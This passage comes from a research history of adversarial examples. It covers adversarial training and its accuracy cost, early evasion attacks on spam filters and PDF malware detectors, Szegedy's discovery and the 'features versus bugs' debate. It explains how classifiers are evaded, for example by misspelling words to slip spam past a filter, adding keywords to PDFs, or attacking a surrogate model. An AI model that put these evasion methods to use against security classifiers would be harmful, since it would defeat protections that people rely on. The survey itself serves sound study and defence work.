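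loss + λ‖∂y/∂x‖

The symbol ∂y/∂x stands for the table of all the rates at which each output changes with each input, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Calculating this for a whole network was too expensive, so they penalized each layer's response to the layer below:

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j. The penalty resembles the one on Lipschitz bounds that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, but it measures the response at the training images rather than the largest possible response at any input.

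The networks became harder to fool, but none became more accurate:

| MNIST network | Clean error, before | Clean error, after | Distortion, before | Distortion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

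The adversarial distortion grew by 12 to 27 percent for three of the four networks, but they also made about 25 to 35 percent more mistakes, a loss of accuracy that Gu and Rigazio nevertheless describe as insignificant. Adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training did almost as well on the network with 200 units per layer, giving the same 2.0 percent error and a distortion of 0.099.

### Training against the worst case

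Two groups independently reached the same formula in November 2015. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, took it from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that still work when the data are slightly wrong. Huang and colleagues described it as learning against an adversary. Both train the weights θ to solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖r‖ ≤ c of loss(xᵢ + r, yᵢ)

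The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make the resulting loss as small as possible. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so both groups approximate it with one gradient step, then update the weights. Unlike the mixed loss of 2014, this procedure trains only on perturbed images. Shaham and colleagues expected it to take about twice as long as ordinary training.

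The two groups' clean error rates, with the most comparable baseline in each case, were:

| Study | Data | Baseline | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | MNIST | 0.91% | 0.67% |
| Huang and colleagues | MNIST | 0.78% | 0.66% |
| Shaham and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 8.64% |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 11.0% |

Both groups found a small gain on digits, but they disagree about photographs. The difference may come from their baselines, since a regularizer is more likely to look useful when a network lacks other regularization. Huang and colleagues compared their method with a network that already used dropout. Shaham and colleagues switched off a standard step that mirrors half the training photographs. The public version of their network included that step and had a listed error of 7.55 percent, which suggests that mirroring helped more than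 adversarial training did.

### What became of the hope

Adversarial training had at first improved accuracy on ordinary images, but training networks to withstand stronger attacks usually reduced it. In 2018, Goodfellow wrote that some defences had improved this accuracy but that the strongest tended to reduce it. One defence for ImageNet lowered accuracy so much that it was worth using only if attackers supplied more than about 7.1 percent of the images.

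The change of purpose explains much of this. Researchers who want accuracy can choose the perturbation size that gives the lowest error on clean validation images, as Miyato and colleagues did, but those who want security have to use the size an attacker might use, even if accuracy suffers.

TRADES, a defence that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows how close the two aims are mathematically. As *SORA* (2026) sets it out, the loss is

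loss(x, y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + r) )

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. This is virtual adversarial training with different settings. TRADES usually limits the largest change to any pixel value, searches with ten gradient steps instead of one, and on CIFAR-10 weights the second term by 6 instead of 1. In 2015 that term served to reduce ordinary error. In TRADES, β sets how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness.

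The best measure of the cost comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design:

| Data | Changes the model should resist | Robust models | Average difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 length of 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps out of 255 per value | 98 | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per value | 30 | −8.5 points |
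| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps per value | 38 | −17.5 points |

About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Among exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. A few robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. The newest model dates from 2024, but *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

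That paper cites two explanations. The first is that accuracy and robustness conflict for some kinds of data, whatever the training method. The second is that networks rely on features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can erase. One such feature is the slight difference in pixel brightness between classes in Fawzi and colleagues' toy example. Training against changes larger than that difference forces a classifier to ignore the feature, even though it predicts the label correctly for every clean image.

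The original hope that training on adversarial examples would reduce ordinary error was best supported where labels were scarce. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues refined their method and got the best results at the time on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones.

Researchers who want both accuracy and robustness still adjust the share of clean images, as the weight α did in 2014. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the sampling weight on clean images raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08 to 92.77 percent and its accuracy under changes of 8 steps from 43.45 to 44.85 percent. For a larger network, the same adjustment raised clean accuracy from 94.19 to 94.56 percent but lowered accuracy under attack from 48.27 to 46.63 percent.

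## Earlier evasion attacks in security research

In 2004, nine years before Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial examples, security researchers began publishing ways to fool classifiers by altering their inputs. They call these evasion attacks. Their classifiers were used to detect spam and malicious files, so people were already trying to fool them. In 2013, before the Szegedy paper appeared, a group based mainly at the University of Cagliari in Italy used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks.

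### Words that get spam past a filter

Spammers had learned by trial and error to misspell suspicious words and add innocent ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this into an optimization problem. They studied the naive Bayes filter, which gives a message the score

score = constant + Σ log( P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate) )

where xᵢ records whether word i appears. Each word changes the score by a fixed amount, so the filter is a linear classifier.

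In *Wild Patterns*, a lecture on the history of the field, Biggio (2025) gives an example of evading a linear spam filter. A spam message contains "start", with a weight of 2, and four other words with a weight of 1 each, for a score of 6. Misspelling "start" and "bang" as "st4rt" and "b4ng" removes 3 points. Adding "campus", with a weight of −4, lowers the score to −1, and the message gets through.

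Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that makes the filter accept the message. They called the result the "minimum cost camouflage". Szegedy and colleagues later posed much the same problem for images, measuring the change by its L2 length instead of a cost per word.

The test data came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of them. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to counter this strategy missed only 93, but it was built with exact knowledge of how the spammer would behave.

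Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed the attacker could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. The attacker starts with one blocked and one accepted message and changes words one at a time to turn one into the other. At some point a single word changes the filter's decision, which usually leaves the attacker with a message close to the decision boundary. The attacker can then add or remove other words to see which ones affect the decision.

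Lowd and Meek proved that their algorithm needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes. It needed a median of 10 to 34 changes against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. Finding those changes took a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages.

Some results resemble later findings with images. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek report that adding random dictionary words made a message look slightly more like spam, while adding 30 well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. The more accurate filter, a maximum entropy model, let through 31 percent less ordinary spam than naive Bayes. But it gave some words much larger negative weights, and an attacker who could query it needed fewer changes to get past it.

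### A nonlinear detector that seemed to resist

By about 2010, researchers knew linear classifiers were easy to evade, and many had begun to think nonlinear ones might be safer. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, seemed to confirm this. Their detector classified PDF files by how their internal parts were organized and ignored their visible contents. With a nonlinear RBF SVM, it missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of 90,834 harmless ones.

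They then tried to evade their own detector. They assumed that an attacker can add harmless content to a malicious file but can't remove anything without risking the attack. An attacker can evade a linear SVM that counts features by adding copies of the feature with the most negative weight until the score changes sign. The example that evaded the linear model did not evade the RBF model.

Šrndić and Laskov next tried mimicry. They took the file that the detector classified as harmless with the most confidence and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files that the RBF model missed rose only from 28 to 30. They give the success rate as 0.025 percent, though 2 in 5,000 is 0.04 percent.

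The result for the linear model is less clear, because they report a 50 percent success rate in one place and a fall in detection accuracy to about 50 percent in another. If accuracy covers the whole test set, half of which was harmless, a fall to 50 percent would mean that nearly every malicious file went undetected. Either way, the linear model did far worse than the RBF model.

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that the RBF model's robustness must come from its nonlinearity, but admitted they had no rigorous explanation. The attack was weak evidence for that conclusion because it used the RBF model only to pick the harmless file to copy, and never searched for the changes that would most lower each malicious file's score. Their own ten-week trial also gave reason to doubt that robustness. In one week, the detector accepted 1,842 malicious files with identical structure, which lay just on the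 benign side of its boundary and raised the share of missed malicious files to 37 percent.

### Following the gradient of the score

In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall that this result made them ask what would happen if someone designed an attack for the nonlinear model. Such an attack can use the gradient of the classifier's score to find which features to change, however complicated the function is. They developed this idea with six co-authors, including Šrndić and Laskov, and described the resulting attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013).

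Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the most the attacker can afford. Biggio and colleagues use projected gradient descent:

1. Calculate the gradient of the objective at the current x and scale it to length 1.
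2. Move x a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If x is now more than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until the objective stops falling appreciably.

(The printed stopping rule subtracts the two scores in the wrong order and would end every successful search after one step.)

The attack continues past the boundary because, as Biggio and colleagues point out, a defender could catch an input that barely crosses it by adjusting the threshold slightly. The attacker should therefore push the score as low as the limit allows. In the earlier two-pixel example, the signs are reversed, so the attacker raises the score instead. The shortest change that reached the boundary had a length of 0.1 and brought the score from −0.5 to 0. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.2 would go twice as far in the same direction and reach a score of 0.5.

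Descending the score can also lead to parts of the input space that contain no training data, where the score may be flat or unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore add an optional term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples:

minimize g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and decreases with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum estimates how common inputs like x are among legitimate ones. The constant λ sets how strongly this term, which they call the mimicry term, pulls x toward legitimate examples, and λ = 0 gives the original attack.

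### A handwritten 3 and 500 malicious files

Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the attack on MNIST. They trained a linear SVM on 100 digits to separate 3s from 7s, then altered a correctly classified 3. They limited the L1 norm of the change to 5,000 grey levels, or 19.6 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Without mimicry, the SVM classified the altered digit as a 7, although it looked little like one. With mimicry weighted at λ = 10, the altered digit looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

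The limit allowed large changes. Goodfellow found that, excluding 1s, the closest two digits with different labels were a 7 and a 9, with an L1 distance of 19.9. The final altered 3 had reached the limit, although the SVM had begun to misclassify it earlier in the search.

Later accounts by the same researchers make the digit experiment sound more advanced than it was. Biggio and Roli describe it as the first demonstration of adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, and Biggio said in a 2025 lecture that the model was an RBF SVM. But the original paper specifies a linear kernel. So does *AdversariaLib* (Corona, Biggio and Maiorca, 2016), which describes their software for repeating the attack. The evidence about nonlinear models came from the experiments on PDF files.

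A PDF file consists of linked objects, with keywords such as /JavaScript and /OpenAction that describe what each one does. A program can update a PDF by appending new objects and a new index to the end, without rebuilding the file (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, 2019). An attacker can therefore add keywords easily, but removing an object may break the file. The classifiers in the 2013 tests counted about 100 keywords, and the attack could only increase those counts.

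Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless files, and allowed the attacker to add up to 50 keywords. The results without mimicry were:

- **Linear SVMs:** The attack nearly always succeeded after adding 5 to 10 keywords. It raised the count of the most useful keyword, usually /Linearized, to its maximum of 100 before moving to another.
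- **RBF SVMs:** The attack also worked, but needed more keywords for the same success.
- **Neural networks:** The attack failed on most files.

They then tested an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but not the training data or the learned weights. This attacker collects 100 other files, asks the target classifier to label them, trains a surrogate classifier on those labels, and attacks the surrogate. The altered files evaded the target only slightly less often than when the attacker knew everything. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels instead gave similar results.

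So the RBF kernel had not made evasion impossible, but the detectors in the two 2013 papers used different features, which left some doubt about Šrndić and Laskov's model. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov resolved that doubt in 2014 by using the gradient attack to evade nonlinear PDF detectors. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (2013), Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto used a different method. They hid malicious content inside harmless PDF files and easily defeated detectors that relied on structure.

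### Why the neural networks looked robust

The networks had one hidden layer and a sigmoid output. Let h be the raw score before the output unit turns it into a probability g of being malicious:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−h))

Biggio and colleagues observed that for many files the descent could not begin. By the chain rule, the gradient of g is g(1 − g) times the gradient of h, so when the network is nearly certain that a file is malicious, 1 − g is close to zero and the output is almost flat. A small gradient doesn't shorten the step, because the algorithm scales every gradient to length 1. But the step barely lowers g, so the search probably met its stopping condition almost immediately.

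Szegedy and colleagues avoided most of this problem by minimizing the training loss for the wrong label instead of the output itself. For a network with this kind of output, the loss for "legitimate" is −log(1 − g), and its gradient is g times the gradient of h. The logarithm cancels the factor that vanishes:

| Probability of "malicious", g | Multiplier when minimizing g | Multiplier when minimizing the loss |
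|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

As the network becomes more confident, the gradient of its output shrinks and the gradient of the loss grows. This difference comes from the objective, not the optimizer. Biggio and colleagues mention L-BFGS as an alternative to gradient descent, but it would have faced the same flat surface when minimizing g.

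The L-BFGS search reduced the MNIST accuracy of sigmoid networks with two hidden layers to zero, which suggests the PDF networks' robustness came largely from the way the attack measured success. The comparison isn't exact, because an attacker can change pixels in either direction and by tiny amounts, but can only add whole keywords to a PDF. Hidden sigmoid units can also saturate, and taking the logarithm of the output doesn't prevent that.

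The mimicry results also indicate that the neural networks were vulnerable even where their output gave the search no direction to follow. Mimicry pulled the search towards legitimate files. This made the attack on linear SVMs less efficient, since it drew the search away from the most direct route, but it made neural networks much easier to evade, because it supplied the missing direction.

### An object detector that changed nothing

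The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks began with an attempt to locate objects in photographs. Drago Anguelov, who led Szegedy's team at Google, describes it in the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *Drago Anguelov*. Their director, Hartmut Neven, suggested taking a network trained to recognize cats and following its gradient back to the image. The parts of the image that changed should show where the cat was.

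Szegedy altered a picture so that the network's answer changed from "cat" to something else, such as "giraffe". He reported that the experiment didn't work, because the picture still looked the same. He spent perhaps two months looking for a bug, and found the same effect on MNIST. Biggio and Roli similarly write that Szegedy and colleagues had expected substantial changes to the object or its background.

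In an undated interview with Scale AI, Szegedy said that he discovered the effect in 2011 but was too lazy to publish it for almost two years. He and his manager had considered a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", which became a section heading in the published work. Wojciech Zaremba then persuaded him to include the finding in a joint paper on several odd properties of networks. Other contributors withdrew their material, and adversarial examples took up most of what remained.

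Anguelov dates the discovery to "2013 or so", which is probably too late, because Goodfellow has a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio that mentions Szegedy's work. Goodfellow knows of no earlier written record. Szegedy's date of 2011 is consistent with the e-mail but comes from memory. The published AlexNet experiments can't date from 2011, because AlexNet didn't exist until 2012.

Goodfellow chose the name "adversarial examples", but security researchers had used "adversarial" in paper titles since at least 2004 for problems with a real opponent. Szegedy and colleagues had no opponent in mind, and deep learning researchers began to discuss attackers only later.

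### How the two searches differed

The two 2013 papers share a central method. Both hold a trained classifier fixed and use its gradient to change the input until the classifier's answer is wrong, but they differ in most other choices.

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test a classifier's security | Study what networks learn |
| Goal of the search | Lowest score within a distance limit | Smallest change that gives a chosen label |
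| Distance | L1 | L2 |
| Visibility | No need to hide the change | Hardly visible, especially in photographs |
| Models | SVMs and networks with one hidden layer | Softmax classifiers, an autoencoder and networks up to AlexNet |
| Data | 3s and 7s, keyword counts from PDFs | All ten digits, ImageNet photographs, YouTube frames |

The distance measure affects what an altered input looks like. Under L1, changing one feature by 10 counts as much as changing ten features by 1, so an attack on a linear model concentrates on the feature with the largest weight. Under L2, spreading the same total change over many features gives a smaller distance. L2 therefore suits photographs, where a faint change to every pixel can escape notice. Spammers and malware authors have less reason to worry about visible changes, since a PDF reader need not display an extra keyword.

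Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible change. They argue that such changes show how sensitive a model is, but that a real attacker would make the largest change allowed so that the error is more certain. They prefer to plot a classifier's accuracy against the maximum change allowed. This is a sound objection to using minimum distances as a security test. But the deep learning result was so surprising because the changes were so small, and an attack that visibly redraws a digit is little evidence of whether a network responds smoothly to tiny changes.

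Each group also had results that the other lacked. Biggio and colleagues evaded classifiers in a real security task, respected limits on how an attacker can edit a file, and simulated an attacker who couldn't see the model. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a leading image classifier with nearly invisible changes and found errors that carried over between different kinds of model. They also trained a network on its own adversarial examples, which Biggio and colleagues had only suggested as a defence.

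### Who was first

Biggio and Roli object to a growing habit of dating research on attacks against machine learning to 2014, when the deep learning paper appeared at a conference. They point to the spam work of 2004, a workshop on the subject in 2007, and several attacks published before the deep learning paper. Biggio repeated the point in October 2025 on a slide headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!", which describes adversarial examples as "independently re-discovered" by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues.

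Goodfellow describes the two gradient-based discoveries as concurrent but acknowledges that Biggio and colleagues published first. Biggio and Roli write of a "parallel discovery" from different starting points. Both sides agree on the order of publication, and neither suggests that one group took the idea from the other.

"Re-discovered" is fair for the general finding that small, calculated changes can fool a classifier, which Dalvi and colleagues had shown for linear filters in 2004. It is less fair for the gradient-based attack on neural networks, because Szegedy found the effect two years before Biggio and colleagues published, if his recollection is right, and the 2012 e-mail also predates their paper. The use of gradients was not entirely new in 2013 either, since Biggio and colleagues say that a 2002 technique for interpreting kernel classifiers inspired theirs.

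The two sides do disagree about who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli claim it for their surrogate experiment, at least when both models use the same learning algorithm. Biggio and Roli have the better case on publication dates. They trained their surrogate on different files than the target, and the attack still worked when they used true labels instead of the target's outputs. Szegedy and colleagues' examples transferred more broadly, including between networks of different designs and from linear models to networks.

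Lowd and Meek's spam research contains an even earlier form of transfer. Their method for attackers who couldn't test messages against the filter ranked words by how much more often they appeared in public collections of ordinary English than in public spam. Naive Bayes calculates its weights in a similar way, so the attacker was in effect building a rough substitute filter from other data. With the best collection for each filter, adding about 112 words was enough to get a typical blocked message past naive Bayes, and about 149 past the maximum entropy filter.

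## What the results said about learned features

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported two odd properties of neural networks. The first was that a single hidden unit, one between the network's input and output, seemed to carry no more meaning than a random mixture of units. The second was the networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Both findings bear on what a network has learned when it classifies images well.

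### Units and random directions

A layer with n units turns an image x into a list of n activations, φ(x). A common way to interpret a unit was to collect the images that activate it most. If they all contain a round stroke, the unit looks like a detector of round strokes. Formally, the researcher picks the held-out images with the largest values of

φ(x) · eᵢ

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the product is simply the activation of unit i.

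Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the images that scored highest on a random direction v in a layer's activations, instead of on a single unit. In a layer of three units, v might be (0.5, −0.7, 0.5), so an image's score would be half of the first and third activations minus 0.7 of the second. They used test digits for a convolutional network trained on MNIST and validation photographs for AlexNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. For example, one unit responded most to digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and the digits that scored highest on one random direction had a round stroke at the top. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in the individual units.

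The researchers judged the images by eye. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Shalizi objected that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In one psychology experiment, people given random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". The 2013 paper lacks the obvious baseline of showing people equally large sets of randomly chosen images and seeing how much meaning they found.

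The objection is stronger for the photographs than for the digits. Most of the printed rows of digit images, for both units and random directions, mostly show the same one or two digits. That would hardly ever happen if the images had been drawn at random, so the random directions were selecting for something. A few rows of pictures can't settle whether units do this better.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each unit matched a concept instead of judging it by eye. They used images whose pixels people had labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, legs and colours. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, then divided the area these regions shared with a concept by the total area covered by either. They counted a unit as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04, a fairly low threshold.

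They then rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network classifies exactly as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. This contradicts the 2013 claim for a network of the same design, although this one was trained to recognise scenes and was examined at an earlier layer. It also suggests why the claim had looked plausible, since a fifth of the concepts still had a detector among the random directions.

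Judging by later work, whether single units are special seems to depend on the architecture. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares switching off single units with erasing random directions. Switching off units harmed particular classes more, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that the share of interpretable units tended to rise after rotation in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and inside the blocks of a ResNet-50.

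### Giving one image the features of another

Collecting the images that strongly activate a unit shows how it behaves on ordinary images but, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, not on slightly altered versions of them. Among all 10,000 test digits, a unit might respond only to those with round strokes, yet still respond to a digit without round strokes after a change too small to see.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. They said the classifiers had built a "Potemkin village", a façade that looks right on natural data but fails on other inputs. They found this especially disappointing because computer vision researchers had been using the distance between two images' network features to estimate how different the images look to a person. That distance is unreliable if an imperceptible change can move an image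 into another class.

A changed label is only indirect evidence for this, because an image can cross a decision boundary while its features barely move. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, a paper first posted in November 2015, attacked the features themselves. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for an image I that solves

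minimize ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖² subject to max |I − source| < δ

They usually set δ to 10 steps out of 255 and used the same box-constrained L-BFGS method as the 2013 attack. The optimization problem does not include class labels.

They mainly used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and mainly targeted its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. In 100 random pairs, the altered image never kept the source's label and received the guide's label 95 percent of the time. At δ = 10, the distance between its features and the guide's fell to an average of 12 percent of the original. In 71 percent of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class.

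Sabour and colleagues moved an image in feature space until it was close to a chosen photograph, in a region full of natural images. This goes well beyond flipping a label. Label flipping may not be surprising, because a class can cover a huge region of feature space and an optimizer only has to push the image just inside it. The researchers also compared which units were active before and after each kind of attack. In the fifth convolutional layer, a label-flipping attack left 70 percent of the active units in common with the original image, but a feature attack left only 33 percent. (Both figures divide the units active in both images by those active in either.) A defender looking for strange activations would find little after a feature attack, because the features look like those of an ordinary photograph of something else.

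*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) connects this to the first finding of 2013, which suggested that meaning belongs to the whole layer rather than to single units. The overall representations of adversarial images were usually far from those of their original class and close to those of the target class, so the instability was not limited to single units.

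It would be natural to blame what the network had learned. However, Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on untrained networks. The table gives the remaining distance to the guide in the last hidden layer, as a share of the original distance:

| Largest change per value | Trained | Random orthogonal weights | Ordinary random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 steps | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
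| 15 steps | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 steps | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An untrained network was about as easy to steer as a trained one, at least when its weights were orthogonal. Part of the reason may be that the optimizer could adjust 154,587 input values to match 4,096 features, although the same experiments showed no simple relation between a layer's size and how closely the attack could match it. Hand-designed features have the same problem. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes earlier work by Tatu and colleagues, who could alter any two images to have nearly identical features under SIFT, a standard method from before deep learning became dominant.

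The attack often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes were large enough to show traces of the guide. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, the attack never reduced the distance between the features below 80 percent of the original. They therefore doubted that the linear explanation covers this kind of adversarial image.

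### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that an adversarial perturbation often consists of real evidence for the wrong class, whereas the "Potemkin village" charge implies that it is meaningless and only a flaw in the network.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change r:

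useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of the minimum over r of y · f(x + r) > 0

The faint brightness difference in Fawzi and colleagues' toy images is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

To test whether real datasets contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely wrong to a person:

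1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to another one.
3. Change the image slightly so that the classifier gives it the new label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test that network on clean images with their correct labels.

If a fixed rule relabels each class as another, every training picture of a dog might be labelled "horse" and faintly perturbed towards "horse". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would call clean dogs horses and get almost everything wrong. A network trained on them can recognise clean horses only if the perturbations contain something also found in real pictures of horses.

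| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, equivalent to a distortion of about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

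Useful but fragile features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, even if the networks are not nearly linear, because networks trained on similar data would learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

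To try to remove the fragile features, a companion experiment changed a randomly chosen image until its features matched those of a training image, much as Sabour and colleagues had done. When an ordinary network supplied the features, the result still looked mostly like the starting image. When an adversarially trained network supplied them, a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had some robustness. Shalizi, in *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, is convinced that the fragile features are real and generalize, but less convinced that networks trained without them would withstand new attacks.

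### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, such as a slight blue tint for airplanes. He attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88 percent accuracy in the random-label version to such traces. This weakens the evidence from that version, but not from the fixed rule, where the visible content of each image consistently points to the wrong answer. The fixed rule's 43.7 percent is therefore better evidence than the random-label version's 63.3 percent.

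Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, saw the result as a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images that another model had mislabelled, and it still generalized to the original test set. On this view, the wrong labels pass on what the first model had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since a classifier can pass on useful features only if it relies on them. The reply seems right, but Wallace's result does show that networks can learn from seemingly wrong labels without adversarial perturbations.

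The most informative objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for perturbations that fool one network f but not ten others trained from different starting weights, by minimizing

loss of f for the wrong label + average loss of the ten for the correct label

He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10. With changes of at most 8 steps per value, the results were:

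| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong label from a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last row counts an answer as right if it follows the fixed rule, under which the right answer for an unperturbed image of a dog is "horse". Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned what a person would have learned from them, which means that his perturbations contained no useful evidence for the new class. Since the perturbations still fooled the original network almost every time, some adversarial examples are simply errors of one network.

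Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed otherwise. They took the lack of transfer as further support for their account, since removing the shared features had also removed the transfer. They also said that networks trained under the fixed rule rely more on the fragile features than on the visible ones. When Nakkiran repeated the ordinary attack with a limit on L2 length, the results supported this (33.2 percent clean accuracy against 27.3 percent agreement with the shifted labels), but the table shows the opposite under the maximum norm, so which features the networks rely on more seems to depend on the attack.

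Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. His images were either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10 percent wrong labels. A simple linear classifier tolerated changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this division and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit no feature of the data.

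*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature in 2019, since they tested only supervised classification. It argues that a truly useful feature should also help under other kinds of learning. That is a reasonable standard for calling a feature part of what an object looks like, but it is stricter than the 2019 claim needed.

### More features than dimensions

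Even if the data contain useful but fragile features, that doesn't explain how a network stores them or why such a small change can activate them. A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the layer, and because that many directions can't all be at right angles, activating one feature partly activates others.

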